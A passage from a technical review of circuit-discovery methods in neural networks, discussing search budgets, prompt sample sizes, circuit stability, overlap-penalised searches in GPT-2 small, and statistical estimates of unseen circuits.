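The compute needed to learn masks depends on the number of gradient steps, not the number of edges, because each step adjusts all the masks together. For example, 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each would take 96,000 forward and 96,000 backward passes. CircuitLasso, the regression method, needs only one forward pass per prompt, but the compute for the regression grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Yin and colleagues counted only two forward passes and one backward pass for EAP-IG when they compared the two methods' compute. This omits EAP-IG's repeated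 steps, so the comparison understates CircuitLasso's advantage.

Studies also differ in what they call a pass. *MechRL* uses twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour and counts one pass for each circuit it evaluates. It reports 11,918 passes for ACDC on the indirect-object task, which would be about 238,000 if it counted each pair separately.

### When more tests help

Mahdavi and colleagues varied the search budget in small simulated networks, each containing a hidden group of three neurons that produced a rhythm. They compared a search that removes one neuron at a time with one that can also remove bundles of neurons. The table gives the average number of neurons left at each budget.

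| Tests allowed | 40 neurons, single removals | 40 neurons, bundles | 60 neurons, single removals | 60 neurons, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38.0 | 19.7 | 58.0 | 43.3 |
| 120 | 36.0 | 16.7 | 57.0 | 40.3 |
| 240 | 33.0 | 11.7 | 55.0 | 34.3 |
| 480 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 51.0 | 21.7 |

Every search kept the three important neurons and lost no performance, so the only effect of extra tests was to let the searches remove more unnecessary neurons. In the 40-neuron network, the search with single removals used about 30 tests per neuron removed at both the smallest and largest budgets. For both searches, the number of neurons removed was still rising at 480 tests.

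The bundle search did better here because the budget was tight. On systems of only ten neurons, with 200 tests allowed, the search with single removals found the smallest solution in all 21 runs, while the bundle search missed it in 11. A comparison of search methods at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

A budget that is too small can also produce a misleading result about the network. Mahdavi and colleagues searched a simulation of 2,488 neurons from a fly's nerve cord, using bundles of three and a limit of 150 tests. The search removed just one neuron at every tolerance they tried, from 0.05 to 0.7. This doesn't show that the network needs nearly all its neurons, because the limit was too low for the search to test each of the 2,416 removable neurons even once. When they let the search remove between 1% and 50% of these neurons at a time and allowed 400 tests, it removed 24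 neurons at a tolerance of 0.10 and 276 at 0.50.

A search that tested 16 candidates before removing each neuron removed 25 neurons at every tolerance. Its budget of 400 tests allowed exactly 25 removals. A looser tolerance should normally allow a smaller circuit, so finding the same size at very different tolerances suggests that the search ran out of tests.

A search that removes more neurons hasn't necessarily chosen them well. In the nerve-cord simulation, removing the 276 neurons chosen by the bundle search lowered the score by 0.490, while removing 276 at random lowered it by 0.502 on average. The choice mattered much more in a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system, where removing the 62,844 neurons the search chose lowered the score by 0.0069, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.727 on average. Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs of the same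 size therefore helps show whether the search's tests did more than shrink the circuit.

### When the search stops before the budget does

The walking simulation mentioned in the first section has 4,604 neurons. The search must keep the stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons, and the published circuit of 148 neurons contains only three others. The search therefore has to pick three neurons out of the remaining 4,459, from about 14.8 billion possible combinations.

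Mahdavi and colleagues' most successful procedure on this network, complement splitting, tries removing a large block of neurons. If the simulation stops walking, the procedure splits the block and tests the parts. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible trios, so a method that can identify any possible trio needs at least 34 tests in the worst case. The researchers ran complement splitting with seven random seeds, with up to 400 tests per run.

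| Seed | Tests used | Neurons left | Same neurons as the published circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 148 | Yes |
| 1 | 74 | 148 | No |
| 2 | 152 | 319 | No |
| 3 | 89 | 4,046 | No |
| 4 | 66 | 148 | No |
| 5 | 97 | 148 | Yes |
| 6 | 80 | 148 | Yes |

Five runs reached 148 neurons, and three of them recovered the published set. The other two stopped with more than half their tests unused, so a higher test limit wouldn't have changed their results. Elsewhere the paper gives the seed 3 circuit as 149 neurons, which would make that run a near success, but the search can still stop early with a circuit more than twice as large as necessary, as it did with seed 2.

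Restarting is a better use of the spare tests. The seven runs used 638 tests, or about 91 each, so a limit of 400 would allow roughly four runs. If each run has a five-in-seven chance of reaching 148 neurons, the chance that all four fail is below 1%. However, seven runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A rate as low as 29% is within the 95% confidence interval, and at that rate all four runs would fail about a quarter of the time.

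Some of the budget also has to go to retesting. The circuits from seeds 1 and 4 replace one of the three published neurons with a different one. They passed the search's test, which allowed a loss of up to 0.35. When Mahdavi and colleagues retested this combination with more precise numerical settings and 32 new sets of simulation parameters, it lost 0.078 on average, more than their stricter limit of 0.05. The published circuit lost 0.017 and passed.

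Even with no failures on 32 sets of parameters, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 sets with no failures.

More processors don't necessarily improve the search either. A version written to run on several processors at once tested the parts of a failed block together and applied all the accepted removals in one step. It reached 148 neurons on one of four seeds, and the other three runs ended with 385, 1,326 and 4,046. Each step was faster but coarser, and the search more often ended with a large circuit.

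### Cost and size at equal faithfulness

*MechRL* compares three searches on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, is 1 if a circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 if they match no better than when every edge is ablated. All three searches aimed for a score of 0.9. ACDC ran with three thresholds, and the comparison uses the smallest resulting circuit that met the target. EAP-IG added edges in order of their attribution scores. The third search used a policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which edges to remove.

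The table shows six of the ten behaviours. The EAP-IG column uses scores based on the logit difference or, for the year task, the probability difference. EAP-IG has no column for passes because choosing edges from existing scores needs no further runs.

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges | Policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
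| Later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (faithfulness 0.89) | 2,448 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 | 2,427 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 3,000 (just below 0.9) | 290 | 2,446 |
| Country and capital | 113 (faithfulness 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (faithfulness 0.89) | 650 (faithfulness 0.89) | 2,364 |

The benefit of ACDC's extra passes varied greatly by task. On the indirect-object task, they produced a circuit about a fifth as large as EAP-IG's. On acronyms, ACDC used 3,401 passes and returned 103 edges, while EAP-IG's ranking took fewer passes and met the target with 100 edges. ACDC's acronym circuit was slightly more faithful, at 0.94 against 0.91.

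ACDC used fewer passes than the graph has edges, probably because it can skip the edges into a component that has no outgoing edges left. On the country-and-capital task, none of its three thresholds produced a circuit that met the target. A smaller threshold would keep more edges and might meet it, but repeating the same search would not help.

On the other nine behaviours, the learned policy's circuits had between 1.4 and 5.8 times as many edges as ACDC's. Once trained, the policy used fewer passes than ACDC, but its training had taken about 600,000. Seven of the ten behaviours were new to it, and adapting it to each took about 40,000 more. In total, finding circuits for the ten behaviours took about 905,000 passes with the policy and about 83,000 with ACDC.

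Without the adaptation step, the policy used about 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC, so after roughly 100 behaviours it would have saved as many passes as its training used. It would reach that point sooner if the ACDC figures cover only the chosen threshold and not all three attempts. The circuits would still be larger, and *MechRL* does not claim to reduce total compute. It aimed to show that a search can learn from one behaviour and reuse what it learned on another.

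The policy's starting point mattered more than additional training on the new behaviour. Policies trained from scratch for 200 rounds generally returned larger circuits than the pretrained policy did after 80 rounds of adaptation, with a median size ratio of 1.65. However, the better starting point required the original 600,000 passes.

The policy's first step kept only the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, and more training could not recover the edges it discarded. For induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, the pool of top-scoring edges needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit. The study therefore left induction out.

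### How many prompts are enough?

EAP and EAP-IG average each edge's score over a sample of prompts. If the scores for individual prompts have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n independent prompts has a standard error of σ/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many prompts.

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by computing the exact effect of every edge on individual prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for the exact effects, but it often exceeded the mean for EAP's estimates. With 100 prompts, the exact scores would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean, and EAP would need at least 400 prompts to be equally precise. EAP would still need far fewer passes, 1,200 compared with 6.5 million. But additional prompts reduce only the random part of its error. If two edges can each do the same job and EAP gives both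 a score of zero, adding prompts won't change those scores.

A small error in the scores can change which edges a circuit includes, because each edge is either in or out. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit. Their true average scores are 1.00 and 0.98, and both scores vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. It takes 5,000 prompts for the difference between the averages to be twice its standard error, or 20,000 if the standard deviation is 1.

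Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to measure how much circuits vary. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset, and ran EAP-IG on each. The table gives the average overlap (IoU) between the resulting circuits. In the subject–verb task, the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
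|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | Not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Many of the circuits for the Llama models performed badly. They gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 69% of prompts in the indirect-object task and 75% to 80% in the subject–verb agreement task. Circuits that fail this often are not faithful by any useful standard, so the low overlap between them doesn't show that the models have many faithful circuits. The circuits for GPT-2 small disagreed with the full model on only 8% to 11% of prompts, so their overlap of 0.67 on the indirect-object task is more informative.

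The circuits may also have been very small. When the researchers compared versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 33 edges. If two seven-edge circuits each have two edges the other lacks, their overlap is only 5/9, or 0.56.

The researchers also generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, and the average overlap rose from 0.56 to 0.79. This is surprising, because new samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size. The circuits' errors also changed, from 66% to 15% for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task. The two experiments therefore probably differed in more than how the researchers drew the prompts, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of using new data.

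Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Of the eight model–task combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this standard.

### A better score from the same prompts

Wu and colleagues reduced the variation without adding prompts. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a signal by its average gradient, so every step between the two prompts counts equally, even if nearly all of the change happens in one of them. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that step:

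score(e) = Σ ∂L/∂a(k) · (a(k+1) − a(k)), summed over the steps k,

where a(k) is the signal along edge e at step k.

Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second. The metric L follows the signal exactly up to 0.9 and then stays constant, so its gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The true change in L is 0.9. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1 × ½ = 0.5, and CEAP gives it 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Both methods use the same passes.

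Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly by effect when the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't cover edges whose effects depend on one another. In the earlier example where either of two edges is enough, CEAP gives each a score of ½, as EAP-IG does, and so can keep both.

The experiments compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, each method found a circuit from each of four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and the four circuits were compared in all six pairs. This was done separately for each sentence template, since different templates can activate different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Better scoring can therefore partly substitute for a larger sample, although four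 samples give only a rough measure of stability.

### What remains with unlimited prompts

EAP-IG always returns the same circuit when the data and settings are fixed. Its average scores converge as the sample grows, so two very large samples from the same source should produce the same circuit unless some edges are exactly tied. Any variation between samples in a small study is therefore noise that more prompts could in principle remove. Removing it would show only that EAP-IG's output had converged, and the network could still have thousands of other faithful circuits.

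A larger search budget need not remove differences between methods. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on the same data. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task, one version returned 10 edges and another returned 28. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better by this measure. The two versions averaged scores across prompts differently and used different replacement signals. More prompts would make each version more consistent, but the two would still compute different quantities.

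More data makes an edge's average score more precise, but the score still depends on the mix of prompts. If an edge matters a great deal for a tenth of the prompts and not at all for the rest, doubling the share of those prompts will double the edge's score and may add it to the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues make a related distinction between two reasons that the circuits found can vary. Finite samples and rough approximations can make the estimate unstable even if only one circuit is correct. Several circuits can also satisfy the same criteria, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not separate these causes.

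One could separate sampling noise from differences between methods by increasing the number of prompts and comparing circuits from independent samples at each step. If the overlap between one method's circuits rises towards 1, sampling noise explained most of their variation. If two methods still disagree once each finds stable circuits across samples, the remaining difference comes from the methods. If a search starts from random values, repeating it on the same prompts with different seeds shows how much the circuit varies with the search path when the sample is fixed.

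More tests can also require more prompts. Suppose a circuit succeeds on 89% of prompts overall but must succeed on at least 90% of a 2,048-prompt sample to pass. It has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. A search that tests 100 such circuits will accept about seven on average, and one of those may be the smallest circuit it finds. Retesting the final candidates on prompts not used in the search guards against this, provided the researcher doesn't keep reusing the same reserved prompts until a circuit passes.

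### Plotting results against the budget

Budget curves make these effects easier to see. They plot the size of the smallest faithful circuit found so far and the number of distinct circuits against the total number of passes across all prompts and restarts, with passes usually on a logarithmic scale. The prompts, the kind of ablation and the tolerance must stay the same throughout. The criterion for counting two circuits as distinct must also be set in advance, for example that they differ by any edge or that their overlap falls below 0.9.

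The curves should come from several independent searches, including those that fail. In the walking simulation, showing only the curve for seed 0 would make the search look reliable, because it would drop to 148 neurons within 80 tests, but the curve for seed 2 would level off at 319 neurons.

Faithfulness can vary erratically as circuits grow. Wu and colleagues measured the absolute difference between a circuit's effect on the output and the full model's, as a fraction of the full model's effect. On one subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, this error was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 in larger circuits. They found that such extreme values usually occur when the full model's effect is close to zero, because dividing by it magnifies a small difference. A search that stopped at the first acceptable error would report 31 edges. Wu and colleagues therefore also record, for each circuit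 size, the worst error at that size or any larger one, so that a single lucky value doesn't determine the result.

A flat curve shows only that the procedure has stopped finding anything new. On the six-node network from the third section, a thousand restarts of a search that removes one node at a time would find the same five-node circuit every time. The curves for circuit size and number of distinct circuits would both be flat, even though a one-node circuit exists.

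In the network with 50 two-component stages, the size curve is again flat from the start, at 50 components, but here no smaller circuit exists. If the tests run in random order, almost every restart finds a new circuit, so the second curve keeps rising at any practical search budget. The size curves for both networks are flat, so a flat size curve doesn't show whether the search has found the minimum or is stuck.

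A stopping rule, such as ending after 20 restarts without a new or smaller circuit, is still useful for deciding when to stop a search. After that, it is often better to use a different procedure that starts elsewhere or removes larger groups. In the walking simulation, complement splitting found a smaller circuit than the bundle search, which used several times as many tests. Establishing that no smaller circuit exists requires a complete count or a valid lower bound, such as the one from blocking sets.

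## What does a sample of circuits say about the circuits not found?

Repeated runs show which circuits a search tends to return. To find others, a researcher can steer the search away from the circuits it has already found. Chen and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and found pairs of accurate sheaves that share very few edges. These pairs prove that one behaviour can have several circuits, but not how many. The sheaves are also more alike than their low edge overlap suggests.

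### A search that avoids earlier circuits

The method of Chen and colleagues, Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion, adds a fourth term, λₒ · overlap loss, to DiscoGP's fidelity, sparsity and completeness losses. If E is the set of all edges and R the edges of a sheaf found earlier, the overlap loss is

(1/|E|) · Σ σ(l(e)), summed over the edges in R,

where σ(l(e)) is again the probability that edge e is on.

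The sparsity loss, weighted by λₛ, is the same sum over all edges. Keeping a new edge therefore adds λₛ/|E| to the total loss, and keeping an edge from R adds (λₛ + λₒ)/|E|. The search can still reuse an old edge if dropping it would hurt performance by more than the extra penalty.

In the earlier toy case, either of two edges, a or b, is enough, and the search keeps whichever starts with the higher probability. Suppose one run returns {a}, and the next run penalizes a by μ for overlap. The gap between b's probability and a's then changes at a rate equal to the gap plus μ, so the search ends with {b} unless a's initial probability exceeds b's by more than μ.

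The completeness loss has the opposite effect. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the DiscoGP paper, defines this loss so that it is lowest when the model without the sheaf gives every answer equal probability. If adding edges never hurts performance, a sheaf fails this test whenever removing it leaves another sheaf intact, as in the earlier example with two chains. Two complete sheaves must then share at least one edge.

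On the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289, that each solve every prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap (IoU) of 4.1%. Removing the smaller sheaf from the model reduces accuracy to 46.2%, and removing the larger one reduces it to 45.8%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%. The first result is surprising because 1,193 edges of the larger sheaf are still in place. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the thousands of edges outside both sheaves interfere with what is left.

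The 4.1% is the lowest overlap the researchers found for this task, so it isn't typical. In a separate 20 runs with the penalty, the first two sheaves overlapped by 12.9%, compared with the 18.5% mentioned earlier for two sheaves found without the penalty. On eight other tasks, the penalised search found pairs with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies of at least 91%.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

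Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to the overlap expected by chance. If two sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges were drawn independently from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, they would share on average

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges,

which is an overlap of 46/2,401, or 1.9%. The real pair shares about twice as many. The standard deviation of the random count is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is more than seven standard deviations above the average.

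The overlaps for the other tasks are further above chance. If the sheaves in each pair are about as large as the average penalised sheaf for the same task, random sets of that size would overlap by 0.6% to 1.6%. The reported overlaps are roughly four to ten times that.

Random edge sets are also a lenient comparison, because most of them can't do the task at all. A working sheaf has to carry information from the input to the output, which favours some edges. But the search penalised every shared edge, so if all 96 had been freely replaceable, the overlap should have fallen below the chance level. Some of these edges may be hard to replace, or the penalty may have been too weak to remove them.

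The two sheaves overlap much more in nodes than in edges. They contain 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and their node overlap is 64.2%. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

### Twenty runs per task

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times on each of nine tasks, both with the penalty and with only the random seed changing. Seven of the tasks come from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. In one of these, the model must continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" and not "himself".

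| Task | Edges in all 20 sheaves: seeds only / penalty | Edges in at least one: seeds only / penalty | Average accuracy: seeds only / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 20 / 11 | 6,560 / 7,382 | 99.95% / 99.59% |
| Docstring | 39 / 18 | 6,719 / 7,314 | 99.61% / 99.04% |
| BLiMP, combined | 50 / 37 | 4,858 / 5,289 | 97.26% / 96.11% |
| Pronoun gender | 21 / 15 | 4,758 / 5,791 | 94.67% / 94.43% |
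| Pronoun number | 26 / 10 | 4,531 / 4,890 | 96.40% / 95.00% |
| Noun number | 17 / 17 | 3,134 / 3,440 | 96.73% / 95.11% |
| Noun number, irregular nouns | 19 / 9 | 3,649 / 3,252 | 98.65% / 96.75% |
| Noun number, with an adjective | 23 / 22 | 3,982 / 4,469 | 96.35% / 95.26% |
| Noun number, irregular with an adjective | 33 / 25 | 4,813 / 5,063 | 95.00% / 93.90% |

With the penalty, the sheaves together usually cover more edges and have fewer in common. They are also slightly smaller and less accurate on every task. The pattern is similar in a second model, Pythia-160M, but the sheaves perform worse, averaging only about 80% accuracy on the indirect-object task.

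Chen and colleagues take the tiny intersections as evidence that the runs do not converge on a common core. But an intersection can only shrink as runs are added, even if the sheaves are very similar. An edge that appears in 90% of the sheaves a search can return has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 sampled sheaves. A table of how often each edge occurs would be more informative, because it would distinguish an edge in 19 sheaves from an edge in one.

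The intersections are also far larger than chance would produce. Three random sets the size of the first three unpenalised indirect-object sheaves would share 0.8 edges on average, but the actual sheaves share 128. Twenty random sets would almost certainly share none, since the expected number is below 10⁻²⁵. With the penalty, the intersection fell to 11 edges at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the remaining four.

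The unions support the same conclusion. Twenty random sets of the same density as the unpenalised sheaves would together cover about 15,000 edges, more than twice the 6,560 in the table. The search kept returning new combinations, but mostly of edges it had used before. In the last five unpenalised runs, only about one edge in six was new.

### The three-edge core

When Chen and colleagues kept only the 11 edges common to all the runs and set everything else to zero, accuracy on the indirect-object task was still above 90%. They then searched these edges exhaustively for the most compact subgraph that still performed well, and found a sheaf of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. Because the search covered only the 11 edges, a three-edge sheaf elsewhere in the graph might do better.

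The three edges form a single route from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies this head as one of two "negative heads" in GPT-2 small, which suppress tokens that the model is about to predict.

A head known for suppressing predictions can solve the task almost alone, probably by counting names. The core leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head has no information about where to attend and should average over all the tokens so far. The repeated name contributes twice to this average and the other name once. A head that lowers the scores of the tokens it reads would then lower the repeated name's score more, leaving the right name ahead. If so, the head behaves differently in isolation than in the intact model, where the negative heads lower the right name's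 score.

These are the three core edges discussed earlier. Removing one hardly affects the full model's accuracy, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without two of these edges, the model still keeps track of the names but prefers the wrong one on more than two-thirds of the prompts. Removing a single edge may do little harm partly because the other negative head often takes over when this one is ablated, as *Copy Suppression* reports.

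### What does a failed search prove?

To see whether the core is necessary, Chen and colleagues removed its three edges from the penalised sheaves, and average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred DiscoGP from using the three edges, it found no sheaf with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the task by prompt template and searched each half separately, DiscoGP found sparse sheaves that performed well without the core.

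In the first template, the repeated name comes first, as in "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to". In the other, it comes second, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". The full task mixes the two equally.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the core looks indispensable only when researchers treat the mixture as a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports the general idea. It reports that examples within one task can rely on different mechanisms, which existing methods may merge into one circuit.

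However, each template alone is an easier task than the mixture. Always picking the second name solves every prompt of the first template, and always picking the first name solves every prompt of the other, so a circuit for one template doesn't need to detect which name occurs twice. On the mixture, either rule scores 50%, close to the 52.3% that the sheaves scored without the core. The core-free sheaves might therefore use position alone, in which case they wouldn't be alternatives to the core on the full task. Running each sheaf on the other template would test this, because a sheaf that relies on position should get nearly every answer wrong.

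The failed search on the full task is also inconclusive. In the removal tests, removing any two of the three core edges from the full model broke the task. If adding edges never hurt performance, each pair would therefore be a blocking set, and every faithful circuit would have to contain at least two of the three core edges.

But adding the remaining non-core edges to a core-free sheaf can turn a working circuit into a failing one. The full model without the core is 31.2% accurate on the mixture, so on at least one template it scores no higher than that. The core-free sheaf for that template does well with a small fraction of the same edges.

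In such a network, a search can fail even though suitable circuits exist. The six-node network from the third section has eight faithful circuits that don't contain v1. If a researcher excludes v1 and starts with the other five nodes, the output is always 0, and removing any single node doesn't correct it. A search that removes one node at a time therefore fails immediately, although the pair {v2, v4} is faithful.

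With these settings and this budget, DiscoGP found no accurate sheaf without the core, but one may still exist.

### Can a theorem prove that other circuits exist?

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap faithful circuits exist under certain conditions. It treats each component's contribution to the output as a fixed vector. For a circuit C and a prompt x, the proof assumes

z_C(x) = z(x) + Σ J_e(x) + r_C(x), summed over the edges e in C,

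where z_C(x) is the circuit's logits, z(x) the full model's logits, J_e(x) the contribution of edge e and r_C(x) a small error. Taken literally, this counts the kept edges twice, because z(x) already includes them. The problem disappears when the proof compares two circuits, because z(x) cancels.

The argument then has three steps:

1. There are far more circuits than distinguishable outputs. Suppose a circuit has s edges, no edge contributes more than B to any output, and the outputs on all the test prompts together consist of D numbers. Dividing the range of each number into steps of size δ gives at most about (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ cells. If there are more circuits of s edges than cells, two of them must fall into the same cell, so their summed contributions differ by at most δ in every number.
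2. If a cell contains enough circuits, they can't all be near-copies of one another, so two of them must have low overlap.
3. Suppose the model's preferred answer beats every other by at least γ on each prompt. A circuit whose logits all stay within less than γ/2 of the full model's gives the same answers.

The counting argument in the first step works only for small sets of prompts. The proof treats the outputs of whole heads and MLPs as "edges". GPT-2 small has 156 of these, whereas the experiments use 32,491 edges. The 156 outputs form about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of 78. If B equals δ and each prompt contributes only one number, D prompts give 157ᴰ cells, so beyond about 20 prompts there are more cells than circuits. With 32,491 edges and circuits of 1,000, the limit would be just under 600 prompts. Two matching circuits may still exist beyond these limits, but the argument no longer guarantees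 them.

The proof has a larger gap between its first step and its last. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but not necessarily with the full model. For example, all subgraphs with no edge into the output give identical logits, and none of them does the task. The proof closes this gap by assuming that the logits of any pruned circuit stay within the required distance of the full model's. This amounts to assuming that the circuits are faithful, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to establish.

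The theorem therefore adds little to the experiments. The pair of sheaves that Chen and colleagues found is stronger evidence for multiple circuits.

### Runs are draws with unknown odds

When a search depends on a random seed, each run returns a circuit from the recoverable set with some probability. These probabilities depend on the starting values, the noise and the objective, and may be very unequal. A circuit can be common in the sample because gradient descent reaches it from many starting points, even if the network doesn't rely on it more than on other circuits.

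Suppose 20 independent runs all return the same circuit. If each run has a probability q of returning a different circuit, the chance of 20 identical results is (1 − q)²⁰. This falls below 5% when q exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that the next run has at most about a 14% chance of returning a different circuit. If nobody specified the circuit in advance, the first run identifies it and only the other 19 test it, which raises the bound to 14.6%.

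This bound applies to the next result, not to the number of other circuits. The remaining 14% could belong to one circuit or be split among a million. For example, a search might return one circuit with a probability of 90% and each of 1,000 others with a probability of 0.01%. In about one in eight studies with 20 runs, every run would then return the common circuit. The search never returns circuits outside the recoverable set, so no number of runs provides information about them.

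The calculation also requires independent runs with the same settings. Runs with an overlap penalty aren't independent, because each depends on what an earlier run found. They are better for finding unusual circuits than for estimating how common those circuits are.

The same formula applies to failures. If a search for a circuit fails 20 times in a row, the search's chance of success per run is probably below 14%, but the circuit may still exist.

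### Estimating the probability of the unseen

If the runs return several circuits, the number that appear only once gives a rough idea of how much is missing. The usual estimate comes from the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, while trying to break the Enigma cipher. If Φ₁ circuits appear exactly once in n runs, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen circuits is

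Φ₁/n.

This works because one of the n results, picked at random, can stand in for the next run. Its circuit is absent from the other results exactly when it appears only once in the sample, which happens with probability Φ₁/n. If 20 runs return circuit A 12 times, B four times, C twice, and D and E once each, the estimated chance that the next run returns a new circuit is 2/20, or 10%.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered a question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fell into six groups with 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members. Three answers were alone in their group, so the estimated total probability of the unseen answers is 3/15, or 0.20. The paper sets the true total at 0.21 and models it as 21 unseen answers with a probability of 0.01 each. But 2,100 unseen answers with a probability of 0.0001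 each would have the same total, so the estimate can't distinguish the two cases.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes when the sample is small. In the example, one more or one fewer group with a single member would change it by 0.067. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 0.5 when many observations are rare. Here the correction raises it only from 0.200 to 0.204, a much smaller change than a single group would make.

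*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 20 runs, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.18, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 250 runs. When all 20 runs agree, the estimate is zero, although the earlier calculation allows a 14% chance of a new result.

Relative error can be a problem even in large samples. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator is consistent for every distribution without further assumptions. If the true probability is tiny, an estimate with a small absolute error might still be several times too large or too small.

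For circuits, the estimate depends on when two circuits count as the same. The 20 unpenalised sheaves for the indirect-object task are all different, so the estimated chance that another run produces a new sheaf is 20/20, meaning practically every further run should produce one. However, only about a sixth of the edges in the last few sheaves were new, so a new sheaf may consist mostly of edges already found. If sheaves counted as the same whenever they shared certain important edges, the estimate could be much lower.

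### Lessons from Rashomon sets

Statisticians face a similar problem when many models fit the same data about equally well. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best model's. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The faithful set is a close analogue, but its members are parts of one trained network rather than separate models.

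*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) distinguishes three ways to explore a Rashomon set, each with a counterpart in circuit research.

| Approach | Use on Rashomon sets | Counterpart for circuits | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Listing all good decision trees or rule sets of a simple kind | Testing every subset of 14 attention heads | How many there are, within the space covered |
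| Sampling | Retraining with new seeds, or switching off random neurons | Repeating a search with new seeds | What this procedure tends to return |
| Targeted search | Looking for the least discriminatory good model | Penalising overlap with earlier sheaves | That a member with the property exists |

A random member of the set can be far from the best one in some respect. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that a model drawn at random may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model of similar accuracy. Circuits show the same gap between sampling and targeted search. Changing only the seed gave a pair of sheaves with 18.5% overlap, while searching for low overlap produced a pair with 4.1%. The first pair alone could lead one to overestimate how much all sheaves for the task share.

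However, the targeted result shows only that the lowest possible overlap between two accurate sheaves is at most 4.1%. It doesn't show how much lower the minimum could be, or how many pairs overlap that little. In their work on predicting whether released prisoners will reoffend, Singh and Castillo used simple scoring models and a solver that either proves its solution optimal or reports how far from optimal it could be. Gradient descent over masks gives no such bound on how far its solution is from optimal.

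*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines an "empirical Rashomon set" as m models that stand in for a full set too large to identify. Researchers usually build one by retraining from different random starting values and rejecting models that miss the performance target, until they have m. Because they choose m, the size of the set doesn't indicate how many good models exist. The counterpart here is the sampled family of circuits.

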